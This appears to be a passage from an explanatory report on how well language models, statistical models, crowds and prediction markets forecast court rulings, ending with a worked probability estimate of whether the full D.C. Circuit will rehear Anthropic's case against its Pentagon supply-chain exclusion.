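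People can also badly misread an oral argument. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*, about police requests for the location records of every phone near a crime. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such requests and had not embraced Chatrie's argument. The Court later ruled 6 to 3 that the government had conducted a search when it obtained his records. But reporters correctly sensed that the government would lose the birthright citizenship case, although the exact split was harder to predict.

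Feldman also explains why a method can predict justices' votes well but case outcomes poorly. If it gets seven of the nine votes right in every case but misses the two justices who decide the close ones, it will be 78 percent accurate on votes but much less accurate on outcomes.

Stiglitz trained one version of a language model with argument transcripts and one without, and the version with transcripts was notably more accurate. Most of the improvement was in predicting the votes of Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor. The transcripts hardly helped with Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett, whose votes a challenger to the current administration usually needs more.

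### Language models trained on the Court

Stiglitz's model is the most carefully documented recent attempt. He started with Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on about fourteen years of Supreme Court cases, using the lower court's decision, the briefs and the argument transcripts. He then tested it on the 2024–25 term, which he had kept out of the training data. He also ran versions of the older models on the same term:

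| Method, 2024–25 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Decision trees from the 2002 contest, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest | 68% | 75% |
| Random forest, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |

When limited to facts available at the time, the older models did no better than always predicting reversal. The crowd did slightly better, but players could read commentary and change their predictions until just before the ruling, while Stiglitz's model had to make its final prediction as soon as the argument ended.

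The model's 82 percent is 46 correct predictions in 56 cases, compared with 41 for always predicting reversal. The two methods differed only in the nine cases where the model predicted an affirmance, and the model was right in seven of them. Coin flips would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. This evidence is promising, but one more term of cases could change the conclusion.

The Brier score supports a similar judgment. The model scored 0.16 on cases, while giving every case a 70 percent chance of reversal would have scored about 0.20. Stiglitz compares his score of 0.17 on individual votes with the 0.35 a forecaster would get by predicting with certainty that every vote will be to reverse. This test is too easy, because confident predictions that turn out wrong worsen the Brier score so much.

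The model was weakest at predicting affirmances, and it correctly predicted only one of the six unanimous ones. It missed *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the justices unanimously upheld a law against the video app on national security grounds. That error is relevant to any company hoping the Supreme Court will overturn a ruling for the government. The model was right about 90 percent of cases decided in June, when the Court decides many of its most controversial cases, because those cases often divide the justices along familiar lines.

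### Asking a chatbot

Asking a general-purpose language model to predict the ruling from the briefs takes far fewer resources. Stiglitz cites work in which Amit Haim and colleagues tried this with several models on the 2023–24 term. The models picked the winner in 76 to 82 percent of cases, slightly less often than the human crowd did that term.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025–26 term. All four models were released before the term began, so they could not have learned the rulings in training. Some of the predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the usual measures overstated the models' skill. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from knowing which justices are conservative and which are liberal. They also predicted too many ideological splits,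 especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes the same mistake in the previous term. A popular AI model, given the briefs in every case, predicted that 21 percent of rulings would be unanimous, but 42 percent were. This bias could also mislead forecasts of AI cases, because judges may decide a fight between the president and an AI company on whether the plaintiff has standing or sued in the right court, even if the fight looks partisan.

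Language models sometimes predict rulings better than the press does. The National Law Review published an experiment in which three legal AI products predicted the outcome of *Chatrie* after oral argument. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the ruling against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. None predicted the actual 6–3 split, but they were closer than the reporters who thought Chatrie was losing.

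The Economist's SCOTUSbot, launched in 2025, takes another approach. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) explains that it builds a "digital twin" of each justice from their votes, speeches and writings. It made forecasts in three of the term's biggest disputes over presidential power. The first one below appeared in April in The Economist's *Our prediction for how SCOTUS will rule on birthright citizenship* (2026), and the others in May:

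| Dispute | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Birthright citizenship, April forecast | Government loses 5–4 or 6–3 | Lost 6–3 |
| Birthright citizenship, May forecast | Government loses 8–1 | Lost 6–3 |
| Dismissal of Lisa Cook | Government loses 7–2 or 6–3 | Lost 5–4 |
| Dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter | Government wins | Won 6–3 |

SCOTUSbot predicted the winner correctly in all three cases. The government had asked the Court to act in each case and won only one, so always picking the side that asked would have been right once. But coin flips would get all three right one time in eight, and many lawyers expected the same results. SCOTUSbot's predicted vote counts were less accurate, and its later forecast on birthright citizenship was further off than its earlier one.

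Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited the public to compete against SCOTUSbot over the whole term. A comparison of their scores would be more informative than three famous cases, but nobody seems to have published one. Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings* quotes Justice Sotomayor as saying that the success of such tools "shows we're way too predictable".

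The models in these tests are already old, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that AI agents have probably also matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, another test of general forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) says AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

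The questions in these tournaments are about elections, economies and wars, so the results don't show how well the same systems would predict a D.C. Circuit panel's rulings. A good general forecaster would presumably start from the base rate and avoid overreacting to politics, which would correct two of the faults that Stillwell and Harrington found. The Supreme Court will issue most of the rulings needed to test the newest models by the summer of 2027, but developers will probably have replaced those models by then.

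### What the betting markets said about tariffs

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 24 cents implies about a 24 percent chance. People who think the price is wrong can profit by trading against it, and their trades should pull the price toward the best available estimate.

The challenge to President Trump's emergency tariffs attracted heavy trading on the two largest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi. Raw Story's *Betting market shift spells doom for Trump's tariffs in Supreme Court case* gives prices for the period around the argument, and Benzinga's *$130 Billion On The Line* (2026) gives one from the morning of the ruling. The table shows the government's implied chance of winning:

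| Date | Stage | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 4, 2025 | Two months before argument | 52% | – |
| November 4–5, 2025 | Just before argument | 36% | 41% |
| November 5, 2025 | After argument | 22% | 30% |
| February 20, 2026 | Morning of the ruling | 24% | – |

The government lost, and Polymarket's squared error on this one case fell from 0.27 in September to 0.13 just before the argument and 0.05 after it. By the last morning, after another 107 days, the error had risen slightly.

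Some lawyers had been more accurate than Polymarket, and earlier. *Trade and legal experts see up to 80% odds* (Ma 2025) reported a month before the argument that experts put the chance of a ruling against the tariffs as high as 80 percent. On the eve of the argument, Polymarket gave the challengers only a 64 percent chance. A business planning before November would have done better relying on the most confident experts, although one case can't show that this works in general.

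One case also can't show whether the market was well calibrated. In a well-calibrated market, sides given a 24 percent chance should win about one time in four, and checking this takes dozens of similar contracts. The exact price is uncertain too. Fox Business' *Prediction markets put Trump tariff win at 24%* reports that the price on Kalshi fell 20 points to 25 percent after the argument, while Raw Story reports that it fell 11 points to 30 percent, probably because they took their readings at different times.

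Fox Business reported a little over $1 million in trading on Kalshi's contract at that point. Most legal questions attract far less. Octagon AI's *Will the Supreme Court hear a case on Trump's tariffs in 2026?* shows about $14,000 traded on a follow-up question, with less than $7,000 in contracts still open. In a market that small, one person with a strong opinion and a few thousand dollars can move the price, and a company with billions at stake in a lawsuit could do so for less than it pays its lawyers for an hour of work.

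Nobody seems to have published a price history for a prediction market on either Anthropic ruling. The question for such a market would have been hard to write. For example, "Will Anthropic beat the Pentagon in court?" has no clear answer, because the company won most of its claims in one court and lost in the other.

Even the tariff contract had this problem. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists Kalshi's markets, reproduces the contract's terms. In the short version, the question was whether the Court would rule that the tariffs "are legal". Under the detailed version, a decision that "reverses, vacates, or otherwise overturns" the lower court's ruling counted, and the government would prevail if this happened "on the merits". If the justices had thrown out the ruling because the case belonged in a different court, traders could have argued about who had won. Alexander complains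 that people on prediction markets constantly exploit such wording. Anyone using a price as a forecast needs to check that the contract's terms cover the event they care about.

### Rulings the model has already seen

A language model can appear to predict a ruling whose outcome was in its training data, a problem researchers call leakage. Testing a model only on rulings issued after its training data ends guards against this, but that date is often uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated it by testing models on events from different times. DeepSeek had given no date for its V3.1 model, and the model answered October 2023 when asked, but the test indicated that its training data ran to July 2024. A researcher who relied on the model's answer would have treated all of the Supreme Court's June 2024 rulings, including *Loper Bright*, as unseen.

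Leakage can also be indirect. Rulings from the same term share a political climate and often a line of reasoning, so a model trained on half of a term's cases has an advantage in predicting the other half. Stiglitz warns about this in discussing an earlier model by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, which used features of oral argument and reached 74 percent accuracy. Kaufman's team split the cases at random between training and testing, so cases from the same term ended up in both groups.

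Stiglitz avoided that by holding out a whole term that began after Meta released Llama 3.1. However, he used other leading language models to extract the legal issues and stakes from each case's documents. If any of those models had already learned how a case ended, its description could have been biased toward the actual result.

The safest test is to publish forecasts before the rulings, as the 2002 team did. Stiglitz has been doing this for the 2025–26 term on a public research log. Supreme Court Report, a website, similarly publishes estimates of the chance that the justices will agree to hear each pending case. The Court grants about 4.1 percent of petitions for which the petitioner pays the filing fee. The site recently gave one petition from the federal government, *United States v. Jackson*, a 72 percent chance. The Court acts on far more petitions than cases it decides, so a few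 terms of these estimates would test calibration much better than any forecast of final rulings.

### The courts and outcomes that forecasters neglect

Nearly all this research concerns final Supreme Court rulings. Daily Journal's *Can AI forecast California Supreme Court rulings?* (2025), one of the few exceptions, describes an experiment with two versions of ChatGPT on a state court's rulings. No comparable test seems to exist for federal district judges or appeals panels, which have issued every ruling so far in Anthropic's dispute.

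Forecasting a panel's ruling should in some ways be easier, because there are thousands of decisions to learn from and the judges' voting records are quite informative about cases involving this administration. The main obstacle is that a challenger may have to decide whether to sue before knowing who the judges will be. Stiglitz notes that the D.C. Circuit chose to announce panels earlier in a case, which helps forecasters, and that it could go back to announcing them later if prediction became too easy. Estimates from voting records are simple to calculate, but nobody seems to have published a Brier score for them.

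Stiglitz, like most researchers, also left the Supreme Court's emergency docket out of his data, so his results don't cover its temporary orders. Those orders are harder to learn from because the Court often doesn't explain them.

Forecasters also usually assume that the court will rule. Colorado replaced its AI Act about five weeks after xAI sued, so there was no ruling on the constitutional arguments to predict. Settlements, withdrawn policies and dismissals as moot have the same effect. Suppose a model puts a challenger's chance of winning at 60 percent if the court rules, and there is a 30 percent chance that the dispute ends first. The chance of winning by a ruling is then 70 percent of 60 percent, or 42 percent. The challenger may still benefit when a dispute ends early, as xAI did, but a model trained only on decided cases can't estimate how often.

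Forecasts of when a court will act may be the least reliable, though the Supreme Court normally finishes its argued cases by early July. Kalshi ran a separate market on the date of the tariff ruling. On the podcast The High Court Report, Feldman discusses the link between the 107-day wait in that case and the six separate opinions it produced. Such patterns are more useful for explaining a delay afterward than for planning around it, because outsiders don't know how many opinions the justices are writing.

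Courts of appeals have no such deadline. Anthropic's expedited case in the D.C. Circuit finished after its ordinary one in California, although Anthropic could reasonably have expected it to finish first. If a company's biggest customer will remove its software in 180 days, the company needs to know whether the court will rule before then, but there is no published, tested method for predicting this.

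## A worked forecast: will the full D.C. Circuit rehear the Anthropic case?

The full D.C. Circuit has about an even chance of agreeing to rehear Anthropic's case. But Anthropic has only about a one-in-eight chance of getting back into the military supply chain this way by the end of 2027. Both estimates depend partly on judgment, so the calculation shows each step separately to let readers substitute their own numbers.

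On October 13, 2026, Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. The forecast comes true if the court agrees to do so. A rehearing by the same three judges, which Anthropic also requested, would not count, and neither would a settlement. The court does not appear to have ruled by December 5, the date of this forecast.

### How often courts grant rehearing

In the year to June 2026, the D.C. Circuit received 23 rehearing petitions for each of its 11 judgeships, or about 253 in total, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. It agreed to at least three full-court rehearings in that period, or about 1.2 percent of the petitions. The rate for full-court petitions could be somewhat higher, because some petitions may have asked only for a rehearing by the panel.

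The Ninth Circuit publishes more detail. These totals add up the yearly figures in the Ninth Circuit's *Unpacking the Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc Process* (2025):

| Ninth Circuit, 2016–2024 | Number | Share of petitions |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions for rehearing en banc | 7,098 | 100% |
| Petitions on which the judges voted | 222 | 3.1% |
| Petitions granted | 96 | 1.4% |

The next year was similar, with 11 grants from 730 petitions, according to Duane Morris' *9th Cir. 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Most petitions fail because no judge asks for a vote. When the Ninth Circuit's judges vote on a petition, they grant it 43 percent of the time. Anthropic is very likely to get a vote, because Judge Henderson, who dissented, can ask for one herself. The 43 percent rate is therefore a much better guide to its chances than the 1.4 percent.

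U.S. Courts' *Table B-10* would also mislead a forecaster, because it counts finished appeals, not petitions granted. It lists no en banc decisions among the 584 appeals that the D.C. Circuit decided on the merits in the year to September 2025, and 42 among 24,318 nationally. It leaves out an important en banc order that the D.C. Circuit issued on a stay in April 2025, and cases that the court had agreed to rehear but not yet decided.

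### Divided panels and disputes over executive power

No court seems to publish a grant rate for divided panels. A rough estimate for the D.C. Circuit is about 12 percent, assuming that a tenth of its 253 petitions followed a dissent and that all three known grants came from those 25 or so. That group would still include many disputes that few people outside the case would care about.

Morse looks at a narrower group. He argues that the full court will probably rehear Anthropic's case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. At least four full-court rulings fit that description:

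- In August 2020 the court let the House of Representatives sue to enforce a subpoena against Don McGahn, a former White House counsel.
- Later that month it refused to order a judge to drop the prosecution of Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser, as the Justice Department wanted.
- In April 2025 it reinstated two dismissed members of federal labor boards, by 7 votes to 4, as Fox News reported.
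- In August 2026 it ruled 6 to 4 that the administration had probably acted unlawfully in canceling billions of dollars in clean-energy grants, according to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026).

These rulings show that the court is willing to overrule its panels on important questions of executive power. They can't show how often it does so, because a list of reversals leaves out every petition that the court refused. The second Trump administration has produced at least eight disputes in which a D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the government and the losing side asked the full court to step in:

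| Dispute | Full court's response |
|---|---|
| Dismissal of the two labor board members | Reversed the panel, April 2025 |
| Dismantling of Voice of America and its parent agency | Refused the part about staff, May 2025 |
| The Associated Press's exclusion from White House events | Refused, July 2025 |
| Frozen foreign aid | Refused, August 2025 |
| Contempt inquiry over deportation flights, first ruling | Refused, November 2025 |
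| Layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Agreed to rehear, December 2025 |
| Canceled clean-energy grants | Agreed to rehear, December 2025 |
| Contempt inquiry over deportation flights, later ruling | Agreed to rehear, June 2026 |

The court stepped in fully in four of the eight disputes. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84 percent. It is probably a little below half, because refusals are usually short orders that attract less attention than grants, so the list may be missing some. A starting estimate of 45 percent allows for this and is close to the Ninth Circuit's 43 percent for petitions that reach a vote.

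The refusal in the Associated Press case counts most against Morse's argument because that dispute also involved alleged punishment for speech. The White House had restricted the news agency's access after the agency kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico". But the panel in that case had only suspended an injunction during the appeal, so the full court could expect another chance to consider the case. The panel in Anthropic's case has already given its final ruling.

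The full court also has less reason to rehear a case when the Supreme Court is about to settle the same question. In December 2025 a panel again ruled for the government on the labor board dismissals. The Volokh Conspiracy called the case "a good candidate for rehearing (and reversal) en banc" given who sits on the court, but added a caveat about the ultimate outcome. The Supreme Court was already considering the president's removal power in *Slaughter*. It doesn't seem to have a similar case about supply chain exclusions before it now.

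### Adjusting the odds

Odds make it easier to combine several pieces of evidence. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 45 percent chance is odds of 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 0.82. Each feature of Anthropic's case then multiplies the odds by how many times as common that feature is among petitions the court grants as among petitions it denies. A feature equally common in both groups leaves the odds unchanged.

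| Factor | Multiplier | Odds | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 0.82 | 45% | Data, but few cases |
| A judge dissented | 1.0 | 0.82 | 45% | Already in the starting estimate |
| Votes available | 1.6 | 1.31 | 57% | Partly data |
| Conflict with the California ruling | 1.1 | 1.44 | 59% | Judgment |
| Order for a response | 1.0 | 1.44 | 59% | Unknown so far |
| National security | 0.7 | 1.01 | 50% | Judgment |

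A dissent improves a petition's chances, but panels in most of the eight comparable disputes were also divided, so adjusting the forecast again for the dissent would exaggerate its effect.

This case stands out because Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented. Anthropic needs the votes of six of the eleven active judges. Democratic presidents appointed seven, so without a Republican appointee's vote it can lose only one of them. Suppose each of the seven votes for rehearing with a probability of 75 percent, independently of the others. At least six of them would do so 44 percent of the time, which is close to the starting estimate. If Henderson has a 70 percent chance of joining them, the chance of getting six votes rises to 66 percent.

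Henderson's vote would be new support, because she provided none in two of the main precedents. She appears among the judges who opposed the April 2025 order in the D.C. Circuit's *Harris v. Bessent* (2025) and did not take part in the clean-energy case. The increase from 44 to 66 percent would imply a multiplier of about 2.5, but the table uses 1.6 for two reasons. Judges respond to the same arguments and to one another, so their votes tend to move together, and an extra potential vote decides the outcome less often than the calculation suggests. A judge may also think a panel was wrong without thinking that the full court should spend months on the case.

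The conflict with Judge Lin's ruling in California adds little to the chance of rehearing. Federal rules reserve en banc rehearing mainly for conflicts with the court's own precedents, the Supreme Court or other courts of appeals, and for questions of exceptional importance. Lin sits on a district court and applied a different statute. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also claims exceptional importance and a conflict with binding precedent. Those are stronger grounds for rehearing. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians have urged the court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Such support is common in disputes this prominent. 174 former judges backed the petition in the contempt case that the court agreed to rehear in June 2026, according to the D.C. Circuit's *In re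 Trump* (2026).

Courts normally ask the other side to respond before they grant a rehearing. Nobody seems to have reported such an order in Anthropic's case. An order would make a rehearing more likely, but it would not be a reliable sign that the court will grant one. JD Supra's *Two Years in Review Rehearing Petitions* found that the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, asked for a response to more than a third of petitions in patent cases in 2021 and 2022 but granted less than 5 percent. The court asked for one in more than 70 percent of cases where an outside group had filed a supporting brief. If the D.C. Circuit asks for a response in 80 percent of cases like Anthropic's and never grants a rehearing without one, an order would raise the estimated chance of a rehearing from 50 percent to about 63 percent.

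The national security setting is the main reason to think the full court is less likely to grant rehearing here than in earlier disputes. In April the D.C. Circuit panel was reluctant to take on "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", and some of the Democratic appointees may share that reluctance. None of the eight comparable disputes concerned what the military buys. But the petition also raises questions about what a statute means and what notice it requires, which judges can answer without deciding how dangerous Claude is. A multiplier of 0.7 reflects a significant but not decisive obstacle.

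The delay so far is weak evidence of whether the court will grant rehearing. By December 5 the petition had been pending for 53 days. The union challenging the consumer bureau layoffs filed its petition on September 29, 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), and the court granted it two to three months later, in December.

Changing every uncertain number in the same direction shows how far the estimate could move:

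| | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| Votes available | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Conflict with California | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| National security | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Chance of rehearing** | **26%** | **50%** | **73%** |

The numbers are probably not all wrong in the same direction, so 30 to 70 percent is a reasonable range for the chance of rehearing. Morse's "likely" fits in the upper half. A forecast of 70 percent, following Morse, would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the court grants the petition and 0.49 if it refuses. A forecast of 50 percent would get 0.25 either way.

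### From a rehearing to relief that matters

A court that agrees to rehear a case usually doubts the panel's ruling, but it may still reach the same result. The executive lost all four of the full-court rulings since 2018 that fit Morse's description. In a fifth case, *Al-Hela v. Biden* (2023), the court reheard a Guantanamo detainee's challenge and rejected most of his arguments. Challengers therefore won 4 of the 5 cases. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, a common way to avoid overconfidence with so few cases, makes that 5 of 7, or 71 percent.

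For this forecast, Anthropic wins only if the court cancels the exclusion. The judges could instead find fault with the notice Anthropic received and leave the exclusion in place, as they did with the Hesai label in August. An estimate of 70 percent is therefore slightly high, and 55 to 80 percent is a plausible range.

Even if the full court agreed to rehear the case, relief for Anthropic would come much later. When the court agreed to rehear the clean-energy case, it canceled the panel's judgment but kept an earlier temporary stay in effect (D.C. Circuit, 2025). *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in the layoffs case. Anthropic has no such order to keep, because the panel refused it a stay in April, so the exclusion would remain in force during a rehearing unless the full court suspended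 it.

The clean-energy case took 336 days from the panel's ruling on September 2, 2025, to the full court's judgment on August 4, 2026. At the same pace, Anthropic would get a ruling in late August 2027, almost a year after the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude. The layoffs case has been slower. The full court heard argument in both cases on February 24, 2026, but had not ruled on the layoffs four months later. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026) reports that the court returned part of the dispute to the trial judge but kept the appeal.

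Even a win in the full court may not take effect immediately. The court put its clean-energy judgment on hold so that the government could go to the Supreme Court, and *En Banc D.C. Circuit Stays Mandate Of Split Ruling* (Mealey's, 2026) notes that nobody opposed the hold. In the labor board case, Chief Justice Roberts suspended the reinstatements two days after the full court ordered them. McGahn did not testify until June 2021, ten months after the full court ruled for the House and several months after President Trump's first term ended.

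Relief counts as timely here if the exclusion is no longer in force at the end of 2027. If Anthropic wins, there is perhaps a 75 percent chance that the court will have ruled by autumn 2027, and a 50 percent chance that no court then suspends the ruling. Multiplying the two gives about a 38 percent chance that a win brings timely relief. Both numbers are judgments. The second allows for the Supreme Court's uneven response to the administration's emergency requests. The Court granted 88 percent of them in 2025 but only about half in the twelve months to October 2026, according to the Supreme Court Report tracker.

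| Event | Chance, given the event before | Range for this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full court agrees to rehear the case | 50% | 30–70% | 50% |
| Anthropic wins | 70% | 55–80% | 35% |
| Relief is in force at the end of 2027 | 38% | 25–55% | 13% |

Combining the three ranges gives 4 percent at the low end and 31 percent at the high end. These figures leave out other ways the exclusion could end, such as a settlement, a Pentagon policy change or a direct appeal to the Supreme Court.

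If the exclusion ended, contractors could use Claude on defense work again, but the Department could still decline to buy Claude because Anthropic rejects its "any lawful use" term. Other AI developers could benefit much sooner, because the full court usually cancels a panel's judgment when it agrees to rehear a case. If it did so here, the panel's broad definition of a supply chain risk would stop binding later panels, even while Anthropic remained excluded.
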